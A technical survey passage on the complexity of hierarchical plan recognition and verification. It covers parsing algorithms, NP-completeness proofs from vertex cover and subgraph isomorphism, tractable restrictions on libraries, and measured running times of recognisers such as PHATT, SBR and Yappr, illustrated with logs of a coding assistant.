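The actions of an HTN have preconditions and effects, which a context-free grammar leaves out. This makes little difference for a finished log, because the initial state and the actions determine every later state, and one pass through the log is enough to check the preconditions. Behnke and colleagues prove that plan verification is P-complete for HTNs whose methods are all totally ordered. This places it among the hardest problems that can be solved in polynomial time, which suggests that many processors working in parallel would not speed it up dramatically. Their proof translates the HTN into a context-free grammar and uses a result about grammars from 1974. The proof assumes that the plan starts from a single task. In an older definition of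 HTNs, a plan starts from a network of tasks, which must then also be totally ordered.

A polynomial bound can still allow long running times. With 1,000 methods of nine steps each and a log of 100 actions, D is 10,000 and D²n³ is 10<sup>14</sup>, which takes more than a day at a billion operations a second. *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions*, by Lin, Behnke and colleagues, gives a faster algorithm. It first splits long methods into methods with at most two parts, and then runs in time proportional to the number of resulting methods times n³. In this example, splitting produces about 9,000 methods, so by this formula the same log needs about nine seconds.

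Their program is based on CYK, an older parser that works from the actions upwards. For every stretch of the log, from action i to action j, it records the tasks that could have produced exactly that stretch. It finds them by splitting the stretch in two at every possible point and looking for a method whose parts produce the two pieces. Some methods have preconditions of their own, which the program checks in the state before action i. Lin and colleagues also index the methods by their parts, because the library is often much larger than the log. Some problems have more than 10,000 methods, while plans are normally shorter than 1,000 actions.

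Lin and colleagues tested the program on 12,367 plans from a 2020 planning competition, with a limit of ten minutes per plan. It gave an answer for 99.6% of the 10,961 valid plans and all of the 1,406 invalid ones. An earlier parser gave an answer for 83.6% of the valid plans and 92.5% of the invalid ones. For a third program, which turns verification into a planning problem, the figures were 99.7% and 97.0%. The researchers suspect that a planner's heuristics help it find an explanation if there is one but are less useful for showing that none exists.

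A recogniser usually has to work with an unfinished plan. In *Using Earley Parser for Recognizing Totally Ordered Hierarchical Plans*, Pantůčková and Barták first run Earley's algorithm on the log. If no goal accounts for the whole log, they add one more position, where any action is possible, and continue parsing. They repeat this until some goal fits, and then check its preconditions and other constraints. In their example, a truck drives to a package, picks it up and drives to another place. With one added position, the parser finds that dropping the package there would complete a delivery.

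An older parser by Barták and colleagues builds plans from the bottom up and tries every action whose preconditions could hold at each new position, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of missing actions. Pantůčková and Barták compared their recogniser with this parser, a version of it that uses Earley's algorithm to rule out some actions, and the 2018 recogniser by Höller and colleagues. They removed between one action and a third of the actions from the end of each plan. The table shows how many problems each program solved within 15 minutes.

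| | Monroe (emergency response) | Satellite | Transport | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up parser | 0 | 98 | 13 | 1 |
| Bottom-up with pruning | 165 | 129 | 23 | 2 |
| Earley recogniser | 247 | 141 | 266 | 49 |
| 2018 recogniser | 342 | 141 | 43 | 68 |

The Earley recogniser outperformed both other parsers in every domain, but its lead over the 2018 recogniser in Transport depends partly on the choice of problems. Pantůčková and Barták used only the first 266 problems, all of which the Earley recogniser solved, because the other parsers could solve only the first few. The 2018 recogniser did better when many actions were missing from the end of a plan. In Monroe, it completed plans with up to 21 missing actions, compared with 10 for the Earley recogniser.

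A problem counts as solved if the program finds a goal that fits the log, even if it is not the agent's actual goal. The Earley recogniser stops as soon as it finds one, so it favours goals the agent could reach in the fewest further actions. If REPAIR and REPORT are the only candidates and the log is "list, read", it returns REPORT, because a report needs one more action and a repair needs two.

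### Ordinary behaviour that does not fit

In the 2020 competition, 24 of the 33 domains were totally ordered, but these domains are for planners, and a planner needs only one order that works. A designer can fix the order of two independent steps without making the goal unreachable, but an observer has to allow for every order the agent might choose. Adding a separate rule for each order quickly makes the grammar very large, and Vilain showed that recognition with unordered steps is NP-complete.

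Even if every method has a natural order, the agent may not finish one task before it starts the next. Suppose a coding assistant has to repair one file and report on another, and it opens both before doing anything else. Its log is "read, read, send, edit, test". In a context-free grammar, the actions that belong to a task must form an unbroken stretch of the log. Even with added rules that allow a REPAIR followed by a REPORT, or the reverse, the parser would fail at the second action, because after the first read the chart allows only an edit or a send. Geib's *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition* gives the example of a parent who does the laundry, cleans the house and watches the children at the same time.

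A single stray action can also leave a log with no explanation, as in the carbonara test by Zhang and colleagues. Repetition is less of a problem, because a recursive method can cover an assistant that edits and tests again any number of times after its tests fail, while keeping the step order fixed.

Unlike Kautz's theory, parsing also doesn't allow a step to serve two goals at once, because every step in a parse tree belongs to exactly one task. The chart uses the same INSPECT for REPAIR and REPORT, but only in alternative parses.

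### Lexicalised plan grammars

Geib and Steedman argue that plan recognition needs *mildly context-sensitive* grammars, which are somewhat more expressive than context-free grammars but can still be parsed in polynomial time. Their example is a bank robber who opens a bag, puts on a mask, picks up a gun and enters the bank. The robber must open the bag to get the mask and the gun, and needs both before going in. They compare these causal links to Dutch sentences in which several nouns come first and their verbs follow in the same order, so that lines drawn from each noun to its verb would cross. Context-free grammars can't represent such crossings in general. But a context-free grammar is enough to recognize the robbery, because the mask and the gun can come in only two orders and the grammar can have a rule for each. It would accept the right logs, although its parse trees would leave out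 the causal links.

The grammars they recommend can also help with the exponential number of goal hypotheses that a recogniser may have to keep if it assigns every early action to a goal. Geib's recogniser ELEXIR uses a *lexicalised* grammar, which stores the structure of plans in the entries for individual actions. For example, the entry REPORT\{INSPECT} for send means that a send completes a report if an inspection has already taken place. In the example library, ignoring the optional listing, read could have the entry INSPECT, edit the entry EDITED\{INSPECT}, and test the entry REPAIR\{EDITED}.

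With these entries, a log of ten reads has one explanation, which is ten inspections for purposes not yet known. PHATT has 1,024 explanations because it must assign each read to a REPAIR or a REPORT. If an edit follows, it may use any one of the ten inspections or belong to something else, so there are 11 explanations, compared with 5,120 for PHATT. ELEXIR can also combine nonadjacent actions, so it allows interleaved plans, though Geib acknowledges that this may increase the running time.

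The designer has to decide which action introduces each goal, which Geib calls the head of the plan. For a bank robbery, he chooses the robber's threat to the teller. If the robber has only picked up a bag, picked up a gun and entered the bank, ELEXIR's only explanation is that these are three unrelated goals. Geib therefore adds a second calculation, in which the observer assumes a goal and measures how much more probable the explanation becomes. Suppose each of the three actions has a probability of 0.01 of being a separate goal, and robbery has a probability of 0.00001. Replacing the three goals with one robbery raises this part of the calculation from 0.000001 to 0.00001, a factor of ten. The result is a score, not the probability of a robbery, and other goals that could use the same actions may also score well. Geib tested ELEXIR on small, hand-made examples and did not report running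 times.

### Actions with parameters

Real logs contain details such as file names, and a method may require the agent to edit the same file it has read. A grammar can express this if its rules have variables, as in REPAIR(x) → INSPECT(x) edit(x) test. *Grounding* the rules, which means writing a copy of each rule for every combination of values, produces an ordinary grammar. A rule with three variables and 100 possible files has a million copies. If the number of variables per rule is fixed, the number of copies is polynomial in the number of files, and so is the parsing time.

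Vilain notes that without such a limit, recognition becomes NP-complete when parameters are combined with ambiguous actions. An ambiguous action may leave a parameter with two possible values, and later steps have to agree with whichever value it took. Twenty such parameters have more than a million combinations, and a chart entry that has to record the combination can no longer represent all of them.

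Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, find that plan verification is harder still for HTNs in general. If rules may contain variables, it is EXPTIME-complete, or PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one part. A fixed step order does not make it easier. In their proof, a task's parameters represent the contents of a computer's memory, and each method changes them as one step of a program would. The plan to be verified has at most one action, so even a very short log can be hard to verify.

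An observer could avoid these difficulties by ignoring the parameters, but would then lose the file names that show which edit belongs with which read. It may be better to keep the variables for short logs and ground the rules for long ones. Pantůčková and colleagues compared the two versions of Earley's algorithm on plans from the 2020 competition. The version with variables was usually faster on satellite plans of 5 to 28 actions, because it did not have to write out the grounded rules first. On Blocksworld plans of 22 to 357 actions, the version with variables failed to solve most problems within five minutes, and the grounded version did much better.

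## Libraries with unordered steps: why recognition is NP-complete

Vilain's polynomial bound applies only if every method fixes the order of its steps. His Proposition 4 states that recognition is NP-complete for libraries that leave some steps unordered and also have abstraction, meaning rules under which one plan is a kind of another. Abstraction adds to the difficulty because it lets the same action count as a step of several different tasks. Vilain took the result from linguistics, where Barton had shown in *On the Complexity of ID/LP Parsing* (1985) that parsing is NP-complete for grammars with free word order.

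These grammars specify the parts of a phrase separately from their order. A single rule that lets a sentence consist of a, b, c, d and e in any order replaces 120 ordinary rules. In 1983 Stuart Shieber adapted Earley's algorithm to use such rules directly. Each of his chart entries records which parts the parser has found and which are still missing, rather than using a dot that moves from left to right. After the first word of "abcde", one such entry replaces 24 entries in an ordinary chart. Shieber believed his algorithm kept Earley's polynomial time bound.

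Barton found cases in which the chart grows exponentially. In an example adapted from one of them, a task consists of five checks in any order, and the agent can do each check with either a special tool for that check or a plain read. After three reads, any three of the five checks may be finished, so the chart needs ten entries for this one method. With twenty checks and ten reads, it needs 184,756. In general, k unordered steps have 2<sup>k</sup> possible sets of finished steps, whereas k ordered steps have only k + 1 places for a dot. If the agent always used the special tools, one entry per position would be enough, because each action would identify its check.

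A large chart proves only that this algorithm is slow. The observer can handle the twenty checks much faster by treating them as an assignment problem, like giving each worker on a shift a job they can do, because each check needs exactly one action. Fast algorithms for assignment problems have existed for decades. Showing that recognition itself is hard requires translating a problem already known to be NP-complete into recognition.

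### The reduction from vertex cover

Barton's proof uses the vertex cover problem, and Behnke and colleagues adapted the proof to verifying HTN plans. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between them, called edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Deciding whether a graph has a cover of at most k vertices is NP-complete.

Let the graph have V vertices and E edges, with k smaller than V. The translation creates one action for each vertex and a log that contains every action E times. The initial task has a single method, which produces three kinds of task in no particular order:

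- *Edge tasks.* There is one for each edge, and it turns into a single action, named after either end of that edge.
- *Non-chosen tasks.* There are V − k of these. Each turns into E copies of the same action, for any one vertex.
- *Filler tasks.* There are (k − 1)E of these, and each turns into any single action.

Together they produce E + (V − k)E + (k − 1)E = VE actions, which is exactly the length of the log.

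Each non-chosen task uses every copy of one vertex's action, so no two can use the same vertex. Together they remove V − k vertices and leave k. Each edge task must then take its action from one of the remaining k vertices, which is possible only if every edge has an end among them, meaning that they form a cover. The E edge tasks cannot run out of copies, because each vertex's action has E copies. The filler tasks account for the remaining copies. The log therefore has an explanation exactly when the graph has a cover of at most k vertices.

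Suppose the graph is the path a–b–c, which has three vertices and two edges, and the question is whether one vertex can cover it. The log is "a, a, b, b, c, c", and there are two edge tasks, two non-chosen tasks and no fillers. If the non-chosen tasks account for both copies of a and both copies of c, two copies of b remain, and the edge tasks for a–b and b–c can each use one. The log therefore has an explanation, and the cover is b.

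The other choices fail. If the non-chosen tasks take b and c, only a remains, so no action is left for the edge b–c. If they take a and b, only c remains, so no action is left for the edge a–b. The log therefore has just one explanation, apart from swapping identical copies. Unlike the "list, read" log, which did not reveal the goal, this log contains enough information to determine the answer, and the observer's only difficulty is finding it.

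Adding an edge between a and c makes the graph a triangle. We again look for a cover of one vertex. The graph has three edges, so the log has three copies of each action: "a, a, a, b, b, b, c, c, c". The two non-chosen tasks use up all the copies for two vertices. Any two vertices in a triangle share an edge, so the task for that edge has no action left. The log therefore has no explanation, as expected, since no single vertex covers a triangle.

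To test whether two vertices can cover the triangle, we keep the same log but change the library to have one non-chosen task, three edge tasks and three fillers. The non-chosen task can take the three copies of c. The tasks for edges a–b and a–c can then each take a copy of a, and the task for edge b–c can take a copy of b. The three fillers account for the remaining a and two b's.

The translation is quick. A computer can turn a graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges into a library of 801 methods and a log of 30,000 actions in well under a second. A fast algorithm for plan verification would therefore also give a fast algorithm for vertex cover.

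This proof does not depend on the order of actions in the log. The library leaves all steps unordered, so "a, b, c, a, b, c" has the same explanation as "a, a, b, b, c, c". Recognition can be just as hard when the agent always finishes one task before starting the next, provided it can do the tasks in any order. In Barton's grammar, each symbol has to match an unbroken stretch of the sentence, and recognition is still NP-complete.

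### Why an explanation is quick to check

A problem is NP-complete only if its solutions are also quick to check. For plan verification, the natural certificate is a list of the methods used, along with the logged action that matches each final step. For the path a–b–c, the list has five entries: one for the initial task, one for each edge and one for each non-chosen task. A checker applies the methods in order, compares the result with the log, and confirms that each action's preconditions held when it was executed.

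This works only if the list is reasonably short, but in some libraries it can become very long. One method may turn task X into task Y while another turns Y back into X. Other methods may produce a hundred tasks that all disappear, because HTNs allow methods with no steps. An earlier algorithm by Höller and colleagues avoided both problems by rewriting the library so that every method had at least two parts. But the rewriting can create exponentially many methods, so their result showed only that the problem is in PSPACE.

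Behnke and colleagues leave the library almost unchanged. They find the tasks that can disappear completely, which takes polynomial time, and give each one a shortcut that deletes it in a single step. With these shortcuts, every valid plan has a derivation in which the network of tasks never shrinks. A step that keeps the network the same size only replaces one task with another. If the same network appears twice, the derivation can skip the steps in between. For a log of n actions and a library with C different tasks, this leaves fewer than n(C + 1) intermediate networks. With 100 actions and 50 tasks, that is fewer than 5,100.

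If the agent supplied its own account of which method each call belonged to, an auditor could check it easily, even where finding such an account is hard. The account could pass the check and still be false, since a log may have several valid explanations. There is also no known way to give a comparably short proof that a log has no explanation. In the triangle it is easy to see why every attempt fails, but nobody knows how to prove this briefly for every graph where it is true.

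### What the result implies about running time

NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Whether P ≠ NP was still unknown in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Even if P ≠ NP, the running time need not be exponential, because some functions, such as n<sup>log n</sup>, grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, as Barton pointed out in 1985.

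Many computer scientists used to assume that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, takes exponential time. The problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An internal Claude model discovered the paper's algorithm, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm is not polynomial and does not affect the proof that plan verification is NP-complete, but it is a reason not to read "NP-complete" as "takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps".

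The reduction builds a new library for every graph, but an auditor might use one library for thousands of logs, and could try to do the hard work in advance. For Barton's grammars, one can write out every permitted order once, as ordinary rules, and then parse each sentence in time proportional to n³. Barton calls this "little more than an accounting trick", because it only moves the size of the expanded grammar into the constant. Ten unordered actions have 3,628,800 orders, and the rules that list them have about 40 million places for a dot (D). For a log of 100 actions, the bound D²n³ then comes to about 50,000 years at a billion operations a second. The expanded grammar would still not cover an agent that interleaves its tasks.

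Barton's proof does not rule out a cleverer form of preparation, but he knew of none. Such preparation would not help enough if the exponential part of the running time also multiplied a term that depends on the log.

### Simplifications that do not help

The library used in the reduction has actions with no preconditions or effects and methods with no ordering constraints. No task reappears inside its own decomposition, which is only two levels deep, and the first level only unpacks the initial task. Behnke and colleagues conclude that verification remains NP-complete under any one or more of these four restrictions. Removing preconditions or recursion therefore does not guarantee faster recognition unless the library also changes in some other way.

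Verification is also NP-complete when the agent may perform actions that no method accounts for. Planning researchers call this task insertion, and it would allow an observer to tolerate a stray action such as the milk in the carbonara test.

Knowing the order of the actions does not make recognition easy either. A checker given a partially ordered plan has to find an order in which all the preconditions hold, and that search alone is NP-complete. A log removes this search because it records the order in which the agent acted. Behnke and colleagues designed their reduction to show that finding the decomposition is hard even without this search.

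Fixing the order of every method makes verification polynomial, as the translation into ordinary grammars showed. A strict rule lets the parser immediately discard most of the possibilities that a loose rule would leave it to consider. Shieber had assumed that rules with a fully specified order were the worst case for his parser, which is understandable because a loose rule seems easier to satisfy.

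### Actions that fit several tasks

The reduction relies on actions that could belong to different tasks. In the log for the path a–b–c, a single b may be the action for the edge a–b, the action for the edge b–c, or half of a non-chosen task. The observer cannot assign the actions one at a time, because a non-chosen task needs every copy of its vertex. If the edge a–b uses even one copy of a, neither non-chosen task can use a, so the two tasks must use b and c, leaving no action for the edge b–c. If every task needed only one action, the problem would again be equivalent to assigning workers to jobs.

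Recognition remains NP-complete even when the log is detailed enough that no action occurs twice. In the full version of his proof, Barton numbers the copies, so the log for the path would be "a1, a2, b1, b2, c1, c2". The edge a–b can use a1 or b1, the edge b–c can use b2 or c2, and a non-chosen task needs both copies of one vertex. The problem stays hard because an action with a unique name, such as b1, can still belong to more than one task.

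Details in a log make recognition easier only if the library connects them to particular tasks. In the example, file names showed which of the ten reads the edit belonged to. Timestamps or serial numbers would have distinguished the reads from one another without showing this.

Barton's construction needs only one unordered rule if the grammar may also contain ordinary rules, though the unordered rule has to grow with the graph. Recognition can therefore be hard even when nearly all methods in a library are strictly ordered, if one long method has parts that the agent can do in any order. An example might be a method called "prepare the release" with forty independent chores.

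### When the decomposition is known

Behnke and colleagues prove that even when the observer knows exactly which methods the agent used, checking that the plan fits them can be NP-complete if the plan is partially ordered.

The methods produce a network of steps with some ordering constraints. The plan is another network with the same number of steps and possibly more constraints. The two are *compatible* if their steps can be paired so that the names match and every constraint in the first network also holds in the plan. If each name occurs only once, there is only one possible pairing and the check is trivial. If a name occurs several times, the names don't determine which occurrence in the plan corresponds to which step in the network. Twenty steps have 1,024 possible pairings if ten names are each used twice, and about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> if every step is called *read*.

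The proof starts from subgraph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether one graph occurs inside another. It turns every vertex and edge of a graph into a step, gives all the steps the same name, and requires each edge step to come after the steps for its two ends. If the smaller graph is a triangle, its network has three vertex steps and three edge steps. Let the larger graph have vertices a, b, c and d, with edges a–b, b–c, a–c and c–d. Its network, which serves as the plan, has eight steps, so the triangle's network gets two unconstrained steps to match.

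The two networks are compatible because the larger graph contains the triangle a–b–c. The triangle's three vertex steps match a, b and c, its edge steps match the edges between them, and the extra steps match d and the edge c–d. If the four vertices form a square instead, the plan still has eight steps, but the networks are not compatible. Compatibility would require three vertices with an edge between each pair, and a square has no such three. A fast compatibility test would therefore also quickly determine whether a larger graph contains a given smaller one.

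This theorem covers partially ordered plans, so it does not apply directly to a log, which is a sequence. But Brand and colleagues show that checking an action sequence against a finished network is also NP-hard, even if the network consists only of separate chains, each with a fixed order. They also cite a 2023 result by Lin and Bercher for networks made up of separate stars, in which several steps are linked only to one central step. The check takes polynomial time if the whole network is a single chain.

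An agent produces separate chains when it works through several strictly ordered jobs and switches between them. Suppose one job is "read, edit, read", another is "read, read, edit", and the log is "read, read, edit, read, read, edit". If the observer assigns the first edit to the second job, that job is complete, and only "read, read, edit" remains for the first job. But the first job needs a read after its edit, and none is left. The first edit must therefore belong to the first job, although the observer could not have known this when the edit happened.

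With two jobs, an observer can track every possible combination of their progress. Twenty jobs with five steps each have 6<sup>20</sup> such combinations, or more than 10<sup>15</sup>. The observer may need to track far fewer, because many combinations are impossible for a given log and jobs with identical steps are interchangeable. But the hardness result means that, unless P = NP, no such saving makes recognition possible in polynomial time in every case.

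## Other restrictions on libraries and what each does to running time

Suppose an agent works on two jobs at once, and each job has five different steps in a fixed order. The agent can interleave the ten steps in 252 ways, so a grammar that lists every order needs 252 rules. An observer can instead track how many steps of each job are finished. Each count runs from 0 to 5, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 possible states, and each new action leads from one state to another. Three such jobs have 756,756 interleavings but only 216 states.

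A library that allows this behaviour lies between totally ordered and fully unordered libraries. Brand and colleagues looked for libraries in this middle range that still allow fast verification. They begin with the case in which the observer already knows which methods the agent used. The observer then has a network of actions with some ordering constraints, and must decide whether the log is one of the orders the network permits.

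### Few parallel jobs

The *width* of a network is the size of the largest set of steps in which no two have a fixed order. A network of width w can always be divided into w chains, each with a fixed order. The algorithm by Brand and colleagues goes through the log and records which combinations of progress along the chains could account for the actions so far. A new action can extend any chain whose next step has the same name, if every step that must come before that step is finished. The log has an explanation if some combination accounts for all of it.

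Steps with no ordering constraints do not count towards the width, because the observer can count them by subtraction. If the log contains five reads so far and the chains account for three, the agent has used two of the unconstrained reads. A network with two chains and a hundred unconstrained reads is therefore as easy as one with just the two chains.

For n steps and m ordering constraints, the running time is at most proportional to n<sup>w+1</sup>(n + m). This is polynomial for any fixed width w, but the exponent grows with w. If a log of 100 actions comes from chains of equal length, there are 2,601 combinations for two chains, about 4 million for five and about 26 billion for ten. A fixed-parameter algorithm would keep w out of the exponent of n. Brand and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists, assuming that the class W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable.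 The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, so the 3-SAT algorithm of 2026 removed one reason to believe the assumption but did not disprove it.

The hardness result for an unlimited number of chains holds even if the log contains only two different action names and no action has preconditions or effects. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether several given words can be interleaved to spell another given word.

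### Few steps that constrain the others

Limiting the chains' length does not help either, because verification is NP-complete for Lin and Bercher's separate *stars*, in which several steps are each linked only to a central one.

Set cover shows why stars are hard. In the earlier example, goal A explains actions 1, 2, 3 and 4, B explains 1, 2 and 5, and C explains 3, 4 and 6. Suppose each goal becomes a job that begins with the action *open* and continues with its own actions in any order, and the log is "open, open, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, open, 1, 2, 3, 4". The first two jobs the agent opened must together supply all six actions before the third *open*, so they must be B and C. With more jobs, finding out which ones the agent opened first means solving a set cover problem.

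Verification remains hard on tree-like graphs, where many other graph problems become easy. It is hard even for separate stars and separate chains, which contain no cycles and so are as tree-like as a graph can be. Brand and colleagues conclude that most of the usual measures of graph structure cannot give a fixed-parameter algorithm.

The exception is the vertex cover number, which is the size of the smallest set of steps that includes at least one step from every direct ordering constraint. We can call the steps in this set hubs. Suppose a method requires thirty edits in any order, then a build, then ten tests in any order. The build is the only hub, so the vertex cover number is 1, although the width is 30.

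The algorithm tries every order of the hubs. For each order, it goes through the log and assigns each action to an available step with the right name. If several steps are available, it picks the one that must come before the earliest hub in that order. This choice is safe, because if a valid assignment used a different step at that point, swapping the two steps would not violate any constraint. In the set cover example, the hubs are the three *open* actions, which have six possible orders. The order A, B, C fails when the log reaches action 6, and B, C, A succeeds.

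With h hubs, the running time is at most proportional to h! · (m + n log n). The factorial grows quickly with h but does not depend on the length of the log, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. The guarantee is weak for long ordered sequences, since a chain of 100 steps has 50 hubs. Width is therefore the better measure for a few long jobs, while the number of hubs suits libraries with many steps that are ordered only relative to a few others.

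Both algorithms need a complete log. An observer may instead want to know whether the steps in a network could lead to a particular state, such as one where a certain file no longer exists. This question can be NP-hard even if the steps have no ordering constraints, because the observer can no longer read the states from the log, and 20 true-or-false facts can form more than a million states. Brand and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when both the width and the number of reachable states are bounded.

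### Extending the results to hierarchies

An observer usually does not know which methods the agent used. The simplest solution is to list every network that the methods can produce and check each one. Suppose the plan starts with q tasks, each task has at most c methods, each method has at most s parts, and decomposition takes at most d rounds. Brand and colleagues show that the number of networks is then at most

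c<sup>q(1 + s + s² + … + s<sup>d−1</sup>)</sup>.

With one initial task, two methods per task and three parts per method, there are 16 networks at depth 2, 8,192 at depth 3 and about a trillion at depth 4.

If q, s, d and the width are all bounded, verification takes polynomial time. With hubs in place of width, it is fixed-parameter tractable if c is also a parameter, but whether c is necessary is an open question. These conditions are strict because each initial task can produce at most s<sup>d</sup> actions, so a log can only be long if most of its actions appear directly in the initial network. Recursion has unlimited depth, so the results also don't cover an assistant that edits and tests until its tests pass, unless the designer caps the number of attempts.

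Brand and colleagues prove that a related problem, deciding whether a library has any executable plan, is NP-hard if any one of the limits on q, s and d is removed, even if every step has a fixed place in the order. The proof does not carry over to verification, because the cubic parser can verify logs for totally ordered libraries of any depth.

### Steps that cannot be confused

Width and hubs describe only the ordering constraints. Barton and Vilain suggested restricting the actions instead. In their view, unordered steps should not slow plan recognition if no two of them can produce the same action. The proof based on vertex cover relies on actions that could belong to several tasks, which this restriction would rule out.

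A strict version of the condition makes verification polynomial. Let A(X) be the set of actions that task X can produce through any of its methods, and suppose that the sets for any two steps of the same method have no action in common. Each logged action can then belong to only one step of a given method, and the same is true of that step's own methods, and so on down the hierarchy. Any task Y in the explanation must therefore account for exactly the logged actions in A(Y), whichever methods led to it. The observer only has to check once for each task whether it can produce its share of the log, working from the bottom of the library upwards. A method succeeds if its steps account for the task's whole share, each step can produce its own part, and the parts occur in the required order.

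Under this condition, the release with forty independent chores is easy to verify if each chore has its own actions, even when the agent interleaves them. But no plan can contain the same action twice, because each action has only one place in the hierarchy. A plan could include two reads only if the log recorded them as different actions, for example by including the file names. The condition also fails if the agent carries out two repairs at once and the log does not distinguish them.

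A looser version allows two steps to share actions if the method fixes their order. Each task then accounts for all the actions in A(Y) between two points in the log. A log of n actions has only about n² pairs of points, so verification still takes polynomial time if the number of steps per method is limited. This version permits repeated editing and testing, since those steps have a fixed order. It still rules out two unordered INSPECT tasks that both produce a plain read.

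### Libraries with variables

A library whose rules contain variables can be exponentially smaller than its grounded version. For such libraries, Lauer and colleagues proved EXPTIME-completeness in general and PSPACE-completeness without empty methods. Both results still hold if all steps are unordered or if the agent may insert actions that no method accounts for.

A very short log can need a very long explanation. Suppose the task COUNT has twenty parameters, each 0 or 1, that together form a binary number. Twenty methods are enough to replace any COUNT except the highest with the next higher one, and another method replaces the highest with a read. If the initial task is COUNT with all zeros, the explanation of a log containing only "read" passes through more than a million versions of COUNT.

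Lauer and colleagues' proof for libraries without empty methods replaces the counter with a computer program whose memory is stored in the task's parameters. The task becomes an action only if the program accepts its input. Every method has exactly one part, so fixing the order of its parts changes nothing.

Empty methods make the problem harder because they let tasks disappear, so even an empty log could come from a network that was once very large. In the second proof, a task can split into several tasks that must all succeed, and each branch disappears when it succeeds. The log is empty, so there are again no actions to order. Without empty methods, a network can never contain more tasks than the log has actions, so a program can try one method at a time and store only the current network, which takes polynomial memory.

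EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The worst case for libraries with variables and empty methods would therefore remain intractable even if P = NP.

Lauer and colleagues checked the domains of a 2023 planning competition and found no empty methods in 11 of the 24 totally ordered domains and 8 of the 11 partially ordered ones. Designers can use an empty method for a task that sometimes needs no action, or they can write two methods for the parent task, one that includes the optional step and one that omits it. The example library does the latter with INSPECT to make listing the folder optional. This becomes impractical when a method has many optional steps, since ten of them would require 1,024 versions.

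The hard cases also need tasks with many parameters. If the number of variables per rule is fixed, plans for a totally ordered library can still be verified in polynomial time by grounding the library first.

### Measured running times

Geib and colleagues compared the running times of the programs PHATT and Yappr on libraries that differed only in their ordering constraints. Each library had 100 goals, two methods per task, three parts per method and a depth of 2, which made every plan nine actions long. They ran both programs on 100 complete logs for each type of order, and the table gives the average time in milliseconds.

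| Order of the steps in each method | Yappr | PHATT |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed | 7.4 | 40.7 |
| First step fixed, others free | 6.6 | 19.3 |
| Last step fixed, others free | 20.3 | 192.7 |
| All free | 15,728 | did not finish |

The ordering of steps in a library affected running time far more than the choice of program did. Yappr was about three to ten times as fast as PHATT where both finished, but it took about 2,000 times as long on unordered libraries as on totally ordered ones. PHATT did not finish the unordered cases even when given several minutes. The shortest times are imprecise because the timer could not measure less than 10 milliseconds.

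Both programs stayed fast when only the first step of each method was fixed. No other step can then begin a task, so fewer actions could be the start of a new plan. If the last step is fixed instead, either of the other two can come first, and the programs have to track many extra goals until the final action rules them out. Each test log contained a single goal, however, so the short times for methods with a fixed first step may not hold for logs with several goals. Such a method produces a star, and the set cover example shows that many interleaved stars can be hard to tell apart.

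Unlike PHATT, the recogniser SBR (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2005) builds one graph of all possible plans before processing any actions. For each action, it finds the matching places in the graph and marks those that can follow the previous action. It can immediately report what the agent may be doing now, though later actions may contradict this. A separate step assembles complete explanations on request.

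Mirsky, Galun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms through Standard Libraries*, found SBR at least ten times as fast as PHATT in 800 test cases, but their SBR was in Java and their PHATT in Python. They also concluded that depth was the only feature of a library that made recognition harder for both programs. Mirsky and colleagues used Python for both in a more extensive comparison in 2022, and described depth more cautiously as the feature with the greatest effect. They started from a totally ordered library with five goals, 100 actions, a depth of 2, three parts per method and two methods per task. They then varied the depth from 1 to 4, the parts per method from 2 to 5, and the methods per task from 1 to 4, with 100 cases for each setting.

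The large effect of depth is expected, because depth appears in an exponent of the exponent in the formula for the number of networks. Greater depth also makes plans longer: with three parts per method, a plan has 9 actions at depth 2 and 81 at depth 4. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of more levels from that of longer plans. A designer who removes a level but makes the methods correspondingly longer may save little running time.

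SBR spent most of its time building the graph, and then processed actions about ten times as fast as PHATT. This suits an auditor who uses the same library for many logs. At depth 4, building the graph took so long that PHATT was faster for short logs. In the worst case, SBR also takes exponential time to assemble complete explanations.

SBR is fast partly because it excludes some kinds of behaviour. The version that Mirsky and colleagues tested cannot explain an agent's return to an unfinished plan after starting another, and it allows recursion only up to a fixed limit. For a log of four actions from students using statistics software, SBR found 2 explanations and PHATT found 6,000. The difference was smaller in the artificial libraries. Only 62 of 1,091 runs had explanations with interleaved plans, and the researchers left these runs out of the timings. Agents that switch between jobs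 more often would produce more such cases.

Mirsky and colleagues also sped up PHATT without restricting the library. PHATT kept rebuilding the same plan fragments for each new action, and storing them for reuse cut its running time by up to 80% on the more complex libraries.

Another way to save time is to postpone identifying the goal. *SLIM* (Mirsky and Gal, 2016) describes a recogniser that connects each action only to the task directly above it, joins these fragments when they fit together, and traces them up to a goal only on request. Mirsky and Gal tested it on 100 logs of nine actions, with a library of 244 rules and five goals. By the ninth action, SLIM took an average of 4.45 seconds, compared with 9.48 for PHATT. The number of hypotheses still grew exponentially and could exceed 10,000, slightly more than for PHATT.

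The figure for SLIM does not include the time needed to find goals. Tracing the 100 most probable hypotheses up to their goals added little time, but tracing all of them added a lot. An auditor who wants to know the agent's goal could therefore save time only by ignoring the less probable hypotheses, one of which may be correct.

The table below gives the complexity of verifying a complete log under each restriction. "Methods known" means the observer knows which methods the agent used. All but the last three rows assume a library without variables.

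| Restriction | Complexity | Behaviour it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| None | NP-complete | None |
| All methods totally ordered | Polynomial | Doing steps in another order, switching between tasks |
| Methods known, separate chains or stars | NP-complete | Ordering constraints between jobs |
| Methods known, small width | Polynomial, with an exponent that grows with the width | Working on many ordered jobs at once |
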